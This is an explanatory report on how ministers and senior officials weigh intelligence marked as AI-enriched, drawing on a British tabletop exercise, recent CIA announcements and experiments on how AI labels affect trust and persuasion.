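# How policymakers interpret intelligence labelled as AI-enriched

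## What is AI-enriched intelligence, and what does a policymaker see of it?

Intelligence analysts tell ministers and senior officials what is happening abroad and what may happen next, using information that is incomplete and partly wrong. Machine-learning systems now do part of that work. They translate intercepted speech, sort through collected material and, since the arrival of large language models, write summaries and drafts. Some of the resulting intelligence is labelled to show that AI helped produce it. The reader may then give the judgement more or less weight than its evidence deserves, or may pass over the label.

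The most usable definition comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which defines AI-enriched intelligence as insights that come "in part or in whole" from machine-learning analysis or from generative AI such as large language models. Hughes and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and also ran a simulated exercise with senior officials. Their definition is wide enough to cover both a finding that a model produced alone from satellite images and a paper that a team wrote over a month from forty sources, one of which went through translation software. A reader who sees only the words "AI-enriched" can't tell which of these they are reading.

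The policymakers considered here are what Hughes and colleagues call strategic decision-makers, people whose contribution materially affects a major national security decision, such as a prime minister, a foreign secretary or the top civil servant in a department. They depend on others for nearly everything they know about a crisis. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name in the CIA's own journal, describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". An analyst who uses a model delegates a second time, to it, and the policymaker may not know.

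### From an intercepted call to a minister's reading pack

British intelligence work has four broad stages: officials set the questions, the agencies collect material, analysts assess it, and decision-makers receive the finished product. Hughes and colleagues expect AI to be used in the collection and assessment stages.

Suppose ministers want to know whether a foreign army is about to reinforce a border garrison. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, intercepts several thousand phone calls in the area in a week, and nobody has time to listen to them all. Speech-recognition software transcribes the calls, a translation model puts them into English, and a triage model ranks them by probable relevance. A person then opens the top fifty. In one of them, two supply officers discuss fuel for "the second brigade". Meanwhile, a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, goes through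 satellite images and marks the shapes it scores as military lorries.

The CIA already has uses for AI including triage, translation and transcription, according to Ewbank (2024), its former deputy director for digital innovation. A 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, set similar priorities for the British agencies, including speaker identification, object recognition and filtering material from bulk collection.

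The call and the images now go to an all-source analyst, who compares them with everything else available, including embassy reporting, press coverage and what allies say. Many such analysts work in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policymakers. A language model may summarise the background file or propose wording for a draft, but the analyst decides what the call and the lorries mean. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses the paper, which then goes into the minister's pack with a few key judgements at the top.

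One of those judgements, about the garrison, rests on a transcript, a translation, a ranking, a count of lorries and perhaps a summary, all produced by models. An error in any of them could have changed the judgement, and some errors are easier to find than others. A linguist can check a translation against the recording. But if the triage model ranked a contradictory call four-hundredth, nobody opened it, and nothing in the paper shows that it is missing. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching one haystack repeatedly while a field of others goes unexamined. They also warn that errors can build up when one model works on another's output, as the triage model does here with the translations.

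Under British rules, analysts choose how much to tell a minister about the methods behind an assessment, including any use of AI. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) bind everyone who writes all-source assessments. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office the government created after the Butler Review of 2004 found that key judgements on Iraqi weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The standards require analysts to record their methods in a fully referenced audit copy, and say that analysts "may" mention those methods in the product itself. They make no separate provision for AI.

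They do require the paper to identify the most important sources and the critical gaps, so an analyst who knew that the translation was shaky would have good reason to say so. But this depends entirely on what the analyst knows. Hughes and colleagues accept that, since their scheme requires the body that produces the assessment to evaluate error rates and pass on any limits that matter. The arrangement is defensible because ministers don't learn which linguist translated a call either, and few could do anything useful with a model's error rate.

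The United States has gone further for analysis "based solely on AI outputs". A framework that accompanied the October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* forbids agencies to circulate such analysis without a warning that enables readers to recognise it. It is uncertain whether that rule still binds agencies under the present administration. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, labels its machine-generated products. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in June 2025 that a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) now surrounds every one of them, Breaking Defense reported. He suggested that no other American agency did this routinely.

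Both measures deal with the easy case, a product made without any human involvement. The paper on the garrison would need no warning under the American wording because people wrote it, however much they relied on models to find and translate the evidence.

### How an assessment expresses doubt

A British reader gets two standard statements about uncertainty, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out both. The older is the Probability Yardstick, which matches a fixed set of terms to ranges of probability. The government says Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original version in the early 2000s.

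| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges push an analyst to pick a side. Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. (Whether readers take the words as intended is a separate matter, which researchers have tested.)

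The other statement is the Analytical Confidence Rating, which describes how strong the basis for the probability is and can be high, moderate or low. Analysts reach it by considering their sources (the information base), how they examined those sources (analytical rigour), and how tangled the subject is and how fast it is changing (complexity and volatility). A short written statement accompanying the rating explains where the remaining doubt comes from.

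In the invented case the minister might read: "It is likely that the garrison will receive a second brigade within a month; we have low confidence in this judgement, which rests mainly on one intercepted call." "Likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. "Low confidence" means that one more intercepted call could change that estimate considerably. Likelihood and confidence vary independently, so an analyst can have high confidence that something has only a remote chance of happening.

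The US equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its scale, as shown in a slide presentation that the National Academies published, extends "likely" to 80 per cent and, unlike the British scale, has a term for an even chance.

Neither British framework has a set place to record the use of AI, though the confidence statement could easily include it. The analyst would only have to add that software translated the call and no linguist has checked it. A model's numerical scores are harder to accommodate. Suppose the classifier gives a shape in a satellite image a score of 0.87 for "military lorry". This is not equivalent to "highly likely" on the Yardstick, though it looks similar. The score concerns one image, and it is meaningful only if that image resembles those on which engineers trained the model. It has no direct bearing on whether a brigade is coming. Machine-learning engineers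 also call such a score "confidence", which already has a different official meaning on the minister's page.

### Trust, reliance and the possible reactions

People often use "trust" to mean either an attitude or the conduct of relying on a source. Llinas (2025), in *Humans and AI Based Communication and Reasoning in Complex Adversarial Domains*, treats trust as an attitude, made up of beliefs and expectations about whether someone or something deserves trust when there is uncertainty and risk. Reliance is how far the source changes what the reader concludes or does. A policymaker's attitude may not match their reliance. For example, a minister who says she distrusts AI might still approve a deployment on the strength of a machine forecast, while a colleague who calls himself an enthusiast waits for the ambassador's telegram before acting. A questionnaire would rank him above her on trust,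 even though she relied on AI more.

Calibrated trust is trust in proportion to reliability. If the translation model is right 95 times in 100 and a second model, which predicts troop movements, is right 55 times in 100 (both figures are invented), a reader with calibrated trust relies on the first and hardly at all on the second. A briefing that raised this reader's trust in "AI" generally would do harm. Calibration also requires a record of correct and incorrect judgements, which ministers seldom get because they see few judgements of any one kind and learn the outcomes late, if at all.

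Researchers have names for three ways in which people respond to machine advice.

- **Automation bias** is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led the reader to doubt it. The minister goes with the lorry count although the defence attaché drove past the depot and found it empty.
- **Algorithm aversion** is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is as good as human advice or better.
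- **Algorithm appreciation** is the reverse, extra weight because an algorithm produced the advice.

Aversion is a mistake by definition, but appreciation is a mistake only when the algorithm has no real advantage. A researcher can test for either by giving two groups the same advice and telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine. Testing for automation bias requires a case in which the machine is wrong and the reader has the means to notice. The same reader could show both aversion and automation bias, by discounting a paper marked "AI" and later accepting an unmarked machine translation without question.

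### The CIA's AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

Accounts differ on how much of the report AI produced. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says the agency used AI "to generate" it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, describes a "fully autonomous" report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, as its headline shows. None of them presents these descriptions as Ellis's exact words. Defense One does quote him using "autonomous", but in a prediction that within a decade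 the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers will manage teams of AI agents. The safest reading is that a model wrote the text. It is unknown whether people chose the sources, checked the draft or approved its release, and under the 2024 framework that could determine whether the reader should have received a warning.

The published accounts don't give the report's subject, name the model, or describe any marking on the report. They also don't identify any policymaker who read it or establish that it left the CIA. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), an admiring write-up by someone who attended, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the arm of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. No other account confirms this, but if it is right, the report was probably raw material for analysts and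 not a finished assessment for the White House.

Ellis said the agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within about two years. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the fuller version of the Defense One story published by Government Executive, quotes him as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." The co-workers will, however, help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. A busy reader reads the key judgements first and may read nothing else. Drafting them is also harder to separate from thinking than Ellis allowed, because a model that proposes "likely" where the analyst might have written "realistic possibility" has proposed a different judgement.

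Later statements have added little. In June, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), promised to take "smart risks" with AI and said that only people can decide which path to follow, according to *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He mentioned neither the AI-generated report nor any label. In September, Ellis told a cybersecurity conference that advanced models were already reaching officers, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. That article contains nothing new about the report either. No British or other allied agency seems to have announced anything comparable by early October 2026.

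That September, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring because of a false intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says an analyst asked a chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air before officials realised the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, and the Pentagon had made no official statement. The story rests on one outlet's anonymous sources, and the officials who read the report were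 military, not ministers. Neither article makes clear whether the report disclosed the chatbot's role. If it didn't, those officials could not have told from the page that it differed from a report a person had researched and written.

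## How did senior British officials respond to it in a simulated exercise?

In January 2024, sixteen senior officials from across the British government worked through a fictional election-security crisis in which an AI system had supplied some of the intelligence. They questioned that intelligence more than they normally would a source. They were willing to open an investigation because of it, but not to make a high-stakes decision on it alone. Hughes and colleagues ran the exercise for their CETaS study, which is still the only detailed public account of officials at that level handling AI-enriched intelligence. It is much less clear whether the use of AI caused the officials' caution.

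### The study and the exercise

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Hughes and colleagues set out to answer four questions:

- When do decision-makers need to know that AI contributed to a report, and at what point in the reporting chain does this stop mattering?
- How should analysts present AI-enriched information so that readers understand its reliability and limits, and does the answer vary with the kind of intelligence or AI system?
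- How can decision-makers learn enough to make high-stakes decisions on such reporting, with an appropriate level of trust?
- What further governance, oversight and training would give assurance that government is using AI-generated insights properly?

These are practical questions about communication. They don't cover whether the AI label makes the same evidence more or less persuasive to a reader, which explains much of what the exercise can't settle.

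The researchers reviewed the literature, consulted a few experts from universities and industry, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Those conversations covered how analysts work and what they believe their readers need, but the researchers observed readers responding to an intelligence product only in the exercise.

In the tabletop exercise, officials discussed what they would do in a fictional crisis. They considered outputs from an invented but technically plausible classifier, and a technical expert was in the room to answer questions. The main aim was to find out how much technical detail officials need before they will trust AI-enriched intelligence in a high-stakes decision.

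Hughes and colleagues did not publish the briefing papers. Their account leaves out the classifier's findings, whether these came with an error rate, and what decision the officials faced. An invented example makes the results easier to follow. Suppose that two weeks before a general election, a classifier screens 10,000 social media accounts and flags 590 as fake. Officials must decide whether to investigate, whether to warn the public and whether to accuse a foreign government.

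### What the officials accepted and what they refused

Officials don't usually look into how analysts produced an assessment. They trust the checks that others have made and take the confidence rating at face value. One interviewee said a report has "gone wrong" if it needs "any skill and interpretation" from its reader.

According to Hughes and colleagues, officials in the exercise scrutinised the AI-enriched intelligence much more than is typical for other sources, and wanted more assurance than usual before acting on it. A minority asked for technical detail, such as where the system had worked before and how it was trained and tested. Most of the others seem to have wanted to hear that someone competent had checked the model. Several liked the idea of a formal scheme for approving models, and one asked for "authoritative statements on the potential strengths and limitations of particular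 models".

All of the officials were uncomfortable with models that people can't interpret. Hughes and colleagues describe this as discomfort with the models' inherent uncertainty, which combines two concerns. The first is that a model may be wrong, as an ambassador may be. The second is that nobody can say why the model reached its answer, so nobody can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the invented case, an official might accept that some of the 590 flagged accounts belong to ordinary voters but still refuse to accuse anyone if no analyst could explain why the model flagged a given account. Publishing an error rate would help with the first concern but not the second. The published account doesn't show which concern bothered the officials more.

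The officials wanted to see open sources and secret intelligence that could corroborate the classifier's output. They were more willing to trust the output when interpretable sources that did not involve AI supported it. This is good practice, but such sources are becoming harder to identify. In the garrison example from the previous section, an official who wanted to confirm the machine's lorry count might receive the intercepted phone call and feel satisfied, because it looks like traditional intelligence, even though it had also passed through several models. Corroboration also takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up whatever time the AI had saved.

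The officials generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine their causes. In the fictional case, they were more willing to believe AI's finding that the accounts were fake than its explanation of who had set them up and why. That is sensible when the AI is a classifier, because its output doesn't include an explanation.

Identification can still go badly wrong, especially when the thing sought is rare. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 accounts are fake. The classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 genuine accounts, which is 495. Only 16 per cent of the 590 flagged accounts are therefore fake. An official who had heard that the model was "95 per cent accurate" could easily trust it too much on the task for which the sixteen trusted AI most. Hughes and colleagues don't report comparing the officials' confidence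 with any measure of the classifier's accuracy, so the exercise can't show whether that confidence was calibrated. They also say that the finding about events and causes held in the absence of a robust process for assuring AI systems. Perhaps officials would trust a causal model that a body they respected had tested and approved, but the exercise didn't offer them one.

The officials saw AI-enriched intelligence as useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but on its own it did not meet their threshold for high-stakes action. This does not necessarily mean that they distrusted AI.

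Let p be the probability that the intelligence is right, L the harm of doing nothing if it is right, and C the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L). Suppose a false accusation against a foreign government would do four times as much harm as failing to make a true one. An official should accuse only if p is above 80 per cent. If a needless investigation would do a tenth of the harm of a missed one, the official should investigate whenever p is above about 9 per cent. An official who put the probability at 60 per cent would therefore investigate but not accuse, whether the claim came from a classifier or a human agent.

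Researchers could attribute that pattern to distrust of AI only if they knew that officials gave a claim a lower probability because a machine had made it. Hughes and colleagues report no probability estimates from the officials. They also excluded the use of AI to justify investigations or warrant applications from the study, so the officials' willingness to investigate does not show that they would approve monitoring a particular person because a model flagged them.

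### The official who felt unable to decide

Technical knowledge varied widely among the sixteen participants. Those with more of it led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of the discussion. One participant said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel "confident enough to make a decision". Another said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model".

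The official who made the first of these remarks expressed no view of the algorithm's quality and doubted only their own ability to judge it, so the response doesn't clearly fit the usual categories of response to machine advice, such as algorithm aversion. The same person probably couldn't describe in detail how MI6 tests whether an agent is telling the truth, but officials already know and trust the process for checking agents' reports. No equivalent existed for the classifier. On this reading, the lack of an institution to check the classifier was as much of a problem as the classifier itself. Hughes and colleagues also lean towards this view, proposing accreditation for models, training for decision-makers, layered technical detail and short expert briefings.

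A minister in a real crisis can't abstain, since doing nothing leaves the fake accounts running. Someone who feels unqualified is more likely to defer to whoever in the room seems to understand the technology, who might be a chief scientific adviser or just a confident colleague. An AI label could then change who makes the decision, even if it didn't change anyone's assessment of the evidence. The exercise offers only a hint of this effect, but a questionnaire about individual trust would miss it.

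### Did AI make them cautious?

The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the AI label. Officials saw the label alongside a model they couldn't interpret, a system with no real record of use and, judging by what they asked for, little supporting evidence. A direct test would give similar officials the same paper and evidence, but tell half of them that a classifier had produced the central finding and the other half that a team of analysts had.

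Any of these might have been enough. Experienced officials would presumably also ask hard questions about a new human agent with no history who refused to say how he knew what he claimed. British officials have particular reason to do so because the Chilcot Inquiry, the official investigation of Britain's part in the Iraq war, stressed that decision-makers must understand how robust their evidence is. Hughes and colleagues cite the inquiry. Officials who follow its advice will look suspicious of any source that offers little evidence and little explanation.

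The officials had long experience of reading intelligence and were unwilling to treat AI in the same way as established sources. Their view probably carries more weight than a similar remark from a member of the public. However, nobody measured how the same officials handle an ordinary report, so the comparison rests on a general sense of what normal scrutiny looks like. AI may well have added to their caution, but how much is unknown, and an exercise of this size was unlikely to show it. Varying just the label, the interpretability of the method and the amount of corroboration would have produced eight versions of the paper, with only two officials for each.

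The small number of participants also limits what can be concluded from their "universal" discomfort. If 83 per cent of all such officials felt it, sixteen chosen at random would all feel it about one time in twenty, so even a unanimous result is compatible with roughly one official in six being comfortable. This calculation is generous to the exercise because it assumes random selection and separate answers. Hughes and colleagues don't say how they chose the participants, and the sixteen spoke as a group in which the most expert did much of the talking. Their views are closer to the record of one conversation than to sixteen independent observations. Apart from "universally", the account uses words such as "generally", "several" and "a minority", without counts.

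The study's executive summary nevertheless states these results as facts about "national security decision-makers". The study's own definition of that group includes cabinet ministers, but it describes the participants only as senior officials. A permanent secretary with forty minutes to discuss a classifier and an expert to consult is in a very different position from a foreign secretary reading a pack in the back of a car. (The forty minutes are a guess, as the length of the session isn't public.)

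The participants also knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the participants' behaviour, a problem known as the Hawthorne effect, but don't say in which direction. If it did, it probably made them more cautious, because few senior officials would want colleagues and AI researchers to see them accept an AI system's output about an election without questioning it. Someone anxious not to seem old-fashioned might instead have been less cautious.

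Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a remark that supports the suspicion that officials are less curious outside the exercise. The University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* describes a panel at which she doubted that many policymakers "understand or care about the operations of tradecraft", meaning the methods analysts and agencies use. This is one person's impression, and she seems to have been speaking mainly of Americans. But it is hard to reconcile with how much the officials in the exercise wanted to know about a classifier, unless the setting influenced them.

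Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee records in its *Annual Report 2023–2025* that the Joint Intelligence Organisation produced 47 Joint Intelligence Committee assessments, 22 intelligence briefs and 166 shorter "Spotlights" in 2023/24. That is 235 papers from one organisation, and no reader could give each of them the attention that the sixteen participants gave to one set of fictional outputs.

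Finally, the exercise covered only the case in which the AI is visible and central to the decision. It provides no evidence about how officials read a paper when models translated and sorted the material but the text doesn't mention them, so readers have no label to respond to.

### What has happened since

No one appears to have repeated the exercise publicly, and the British government doesn't seem to have published a formal response to the study.

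The UK government welcomed the study on the day it was published, 23 April 2024. Its *AI will be key to future national security decision making* presents the research mainly as a case for using AI, while noting that AI adds some risks that call for training and guidance. It mentions neither the exercise nor the officials' reluctance. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings". Five weeks later, on 30 May, Parliament dissolved for a general election that brought in a new government. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation, had no members until 16 December.

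The committee's later entries on the Joint Intelligence Organisation don't mention the study or any guidance on AI, but little can be concluded from this because they stop at March 2024, a few weeks before the study was published. They do show that in 2022/23 the organisation, which commissioned the study, was already developing INDEX, a platform for sharing assessments across departments that would use machine learning to help analysts find relevant material.

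The most specific recommendation was that PHIA, the office that sets assessment standards, should write guidance on describing the limits of AI-enriched intelligence. PHIA is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which co-sponsored the study and so could carry this out. Eleven months later, the UK government published PHIA's analytical standards and an explanation of how assessments express uncertainty. Neither document mentions AI. PHIA may have issued internal guidance, so the public can't tell whether anyone acted on the recommendation.

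*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a later paper written jointly for CETaS and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), examines whether AI can assess geopolitical events well enough to warn governments of a crisis. According to SCSP's summary of the paper, current systems still struggle to predict unforeseen flashpoints reliably, but progress is rapid. This is relevant to how much officials should trust such forecasts, but the paper does not test how much they trust them in practice.

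The sixteen officials wanted assurance above all. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that a range of factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. The paper covers a commercial market, and an intelligence agency might test its models without using that market. Still, the findings suggest that the conditions behind the officials' caution had not disappeared two years later.

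American research has focused on the people who write intelligence. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) is about how to foster calibrated trust in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, when their outputs are uncertain. The paper says it "remains unclear" how analysts use the uncertainty information these models produce, and proposes a study to find out. If researchers don't yet know this about analysts, who work with the models directly, they know even less about the ministers who read the result.

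The exercise used a classifier, and it took place more than two years before the CIA announced its first AI-generated report. Unlike a classifier's output, a language model's report includes reasons in fluent prose. Readers may therefore find it interpretable, even though those reasons need not match the process that produced its conclusion. The discomfort that all sixteen officials felt with opaque models may not extend to a system that appears to explain its conclusions.

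Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life. The exercise lasted a single day, so it couldn't test that prediction. According to the University of Virginia, Hersman described another way officials might come to accept less assurance. She said many leaders have been sceptical of intelligence since the failure over Iraq, and when they grow frustrated that agencies won't reveal the sources and methods behind a conclusion, they may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers. Those models are also opaque, and no analyst would have checked their answers or given them a confidence rating.

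## Does an AI label raise or lower trust in the same text?

Members of the public usually rate a text slightly lower when a label says that AI wrote it, and they have less trust in people who admit to using AI. The label seems to have much less effect on whether the text changes their minds. These findings come from experiments that included a comparison group, which the British exercise lacked.

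### How researchers isolate a label

Researchers randomly assign readers to groups that see the same text attributed to an AI, to a person or, in some experiments, to nobody. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and opinion of AI, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the attribution is the likely cause.

The results of these experiments seem to conflict, mainly because researchers ask readers different questions. Some ask whether the text is accurate, and others ask how much readers trust the person or organisation behind it. A few ask for readers' opinions on the subject before and after reading. This measures persuasion, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring reliance. Readers can rate a text poorly and still end up agreeing with it.

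### Does a label weaken the argument?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short persuasive message about it and rated it again. The four policies included drug imports and salaries for college athletes. Few people have settled views on these subjects, so the messages and labels had a good chance of making a difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

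Support moved by 9.74 points on average. It moved 1.04 points less among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate readers thought the message was, how confident they were in their own view or whether they would share it. In the AI group, 94.6 per cent believed that an AI was the author, so readers had not ignored the label.

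The difference in persuasion between the AI label and the human label wasn't statistically significant, but there could still be a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 2.89 points less persuasion with the AI label to 0.80 points more. A 2.89-point reduction would be nearly 30 per cent of the message's effect. Gallegos and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a gap of 3 points and acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one.

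Two further results suggest that the AI label may carry a small penalty. When Gallegos and colleagues left out readers who didn't believe the label, the gap between AI and human authorship grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. But this exclusion removed 74 people from the human group and only 29 from the AI group. People who doubt that an expert wrote a message are probably less impressed by it, so dropping them would make the human label look better than it was. Older readers also reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. Age was the only one of five background characteristics that made a difference, so this result could be a fluke, but it may matter here because senior officials tend to be older than the average participant in an online survey.

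The comparison with unlabelled text also needs care, because readers who see no label guess who wrote the text. In this experiment, 39 per cent of them thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A minister who opens an unmarked assessment presumably assumes analysts wrote it. An AI label would change the minister's belief about the author from human to AI, so this case is closer to the comparison between AI and human labels than to the comparison between an AI label and no label.

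Gallegos and colleagues published the work in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns lawmakers that labels may not be enough on their own. Lawmakers worry about propaganda and want a label to make readers resist it. For an intelligence agency, a label that doesn't affect persuasion wouldn't cause ministers to dismiss sound analysis, but it wouldn't protect them from a bad product either.

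### Does a label make the text seem less accurate?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a clear but small effect on ratings. They had a better sample than most researchers in this field, with 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024 they all read an article, laid out like a BBC news page, about universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). For about half, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

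Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other readers did, and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The two groups hardly differed in their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation. The gap in accuracy ratings did not change significantly with whether the article argued for basic income or gave both sides.

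Unfamiliarity with AI may have caused part of the penalty. Wang and colleagues gave half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, although they had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem normal. In 2024, about half of those who read it had previously heard little or nothing about generative AI. The penalty might be smaller today, but nobody has repeated the experiment.

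The result on policy support is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems, because Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after everyone had read an article. They therefore couldn't tell how much the article had changed anyone's mind. If it persuaded nobody, the label could not have made it less persuasive. Many people also hold political views on basic income that a single article is unlikely to change. The American experiment is the better test because its messages did change opinions.

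Wang and colleagues found that an AI label lowered readers' ratings of accuracy, but Gallegos and colleagues did not. Sample size may partly explain the difference, since each British group had about 1,900 readers and each American group had a little over 500. The labels also differed. "An expert AI model" implies expertise, while "ChatGPT" is a product that readers may have found unreliable or never heard of.

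### Readers preferred the AI's text and the human's name

Everyone in those experiments read the same text, so the results can't show how the effect of a label compares with that of the writing. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately, using answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some answers, and GPT-4 wrote others of similar length. The researchers labelled answers of both kinds as written by either professionals or AI, so some labels were false. In an online survey, 142 people each rated their trust in six answers on a five-point scale.

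| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as a professional's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| A health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

On average, the AI label lowered trust by 0.22 points, whether the model or a professional had written the answer. The model's answers scored 0.08 points higher than the professionals'. Readers therefore slightly preferred the AI's writing under either label, but the label affected their trust more than the writing did. One participant wrote that the AI label "makes me trust it less and view the information more critically". Others said they ignored the label and checked the information elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also report that a laboratory study with 40 people supported the survey's findings.

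More than nine in ten of the survey's participants were under 35. Each saw both labels in turn, which may have drawn attention to the difference, but marked and unmarked papers would also be side by side in a minister's pack. The experiment doesn't show whether the lower trust was a mistake, because Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether readers' trust matched the accuracy of the answers.

### Do readers trust the person who used AI?

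Trust falls most when researchers ask about the author. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments, on cases that included supervisors, analysts and investment funds. In each, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16 per cent among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18 per cent among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI, and 20 per cent among clients when graphic designers disclosed it.

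Schilke and Reimann explain this in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for general readers, they say people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity. In one of its experiments, disclosure lowered all three, which in turn lowered trust.

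A client might think a logo excellent and still feel the designer had cut corners. Schilke and Reimann found that algorithm aversion did not fully explain the loss of trust from disclosing AI use. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear, and it persisted when disclosure was compulsory. Concealing AI use was riskier, because trust fell further when a third party exposed it.

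If officials reacted in the same way, a label on an assessment might damage the analysts' reputation more than it damaged confidence in the judgement itself. It could also reduce trust in the same team's later papers, including those written without AI. This is uncertain because graphic designers sell their own effort, whereas a minister wants to know whether a brigade is coming and may not care how much work the analysis took.

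### Do ratings and persuasion really come apart?

Expressing the effects on texts as a share of each scale's range makes them easier to compare.

| Experiment | Outcome | AI label compared with | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in the information | Human label | −0.22 | 5.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | No label | −0.163 | 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest in the policy | No label | −0.096 | 3.2% |
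| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for the policy | Human label | −1.04, not significant | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Support for the policy | No label | −0.022, not significant | 0.6% |

Ratings fall by a few per cent of the scale when a text is labelled as AI, while policy support barely changes. These results don't establish that readers who rate the labelled text lower still believe it.

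If a text persuades people in proportion to how accurate they think it is, a label that makes it seem 4 per cent less accurate would reduce a 9.74-point shift in opinion to about 9.35 points. Gallegos and colleagues needed some 500 readers per label to detect a gap of 3 points. Because the required number rises with the square of the precision, detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take about 28,000. An experiment the size of theirs would therefore probably produce the American result even if persuasion fell in proportion to accuracy ratings. The data do support the more modest conclusion that any loss of persuasion is small in absolute terms.

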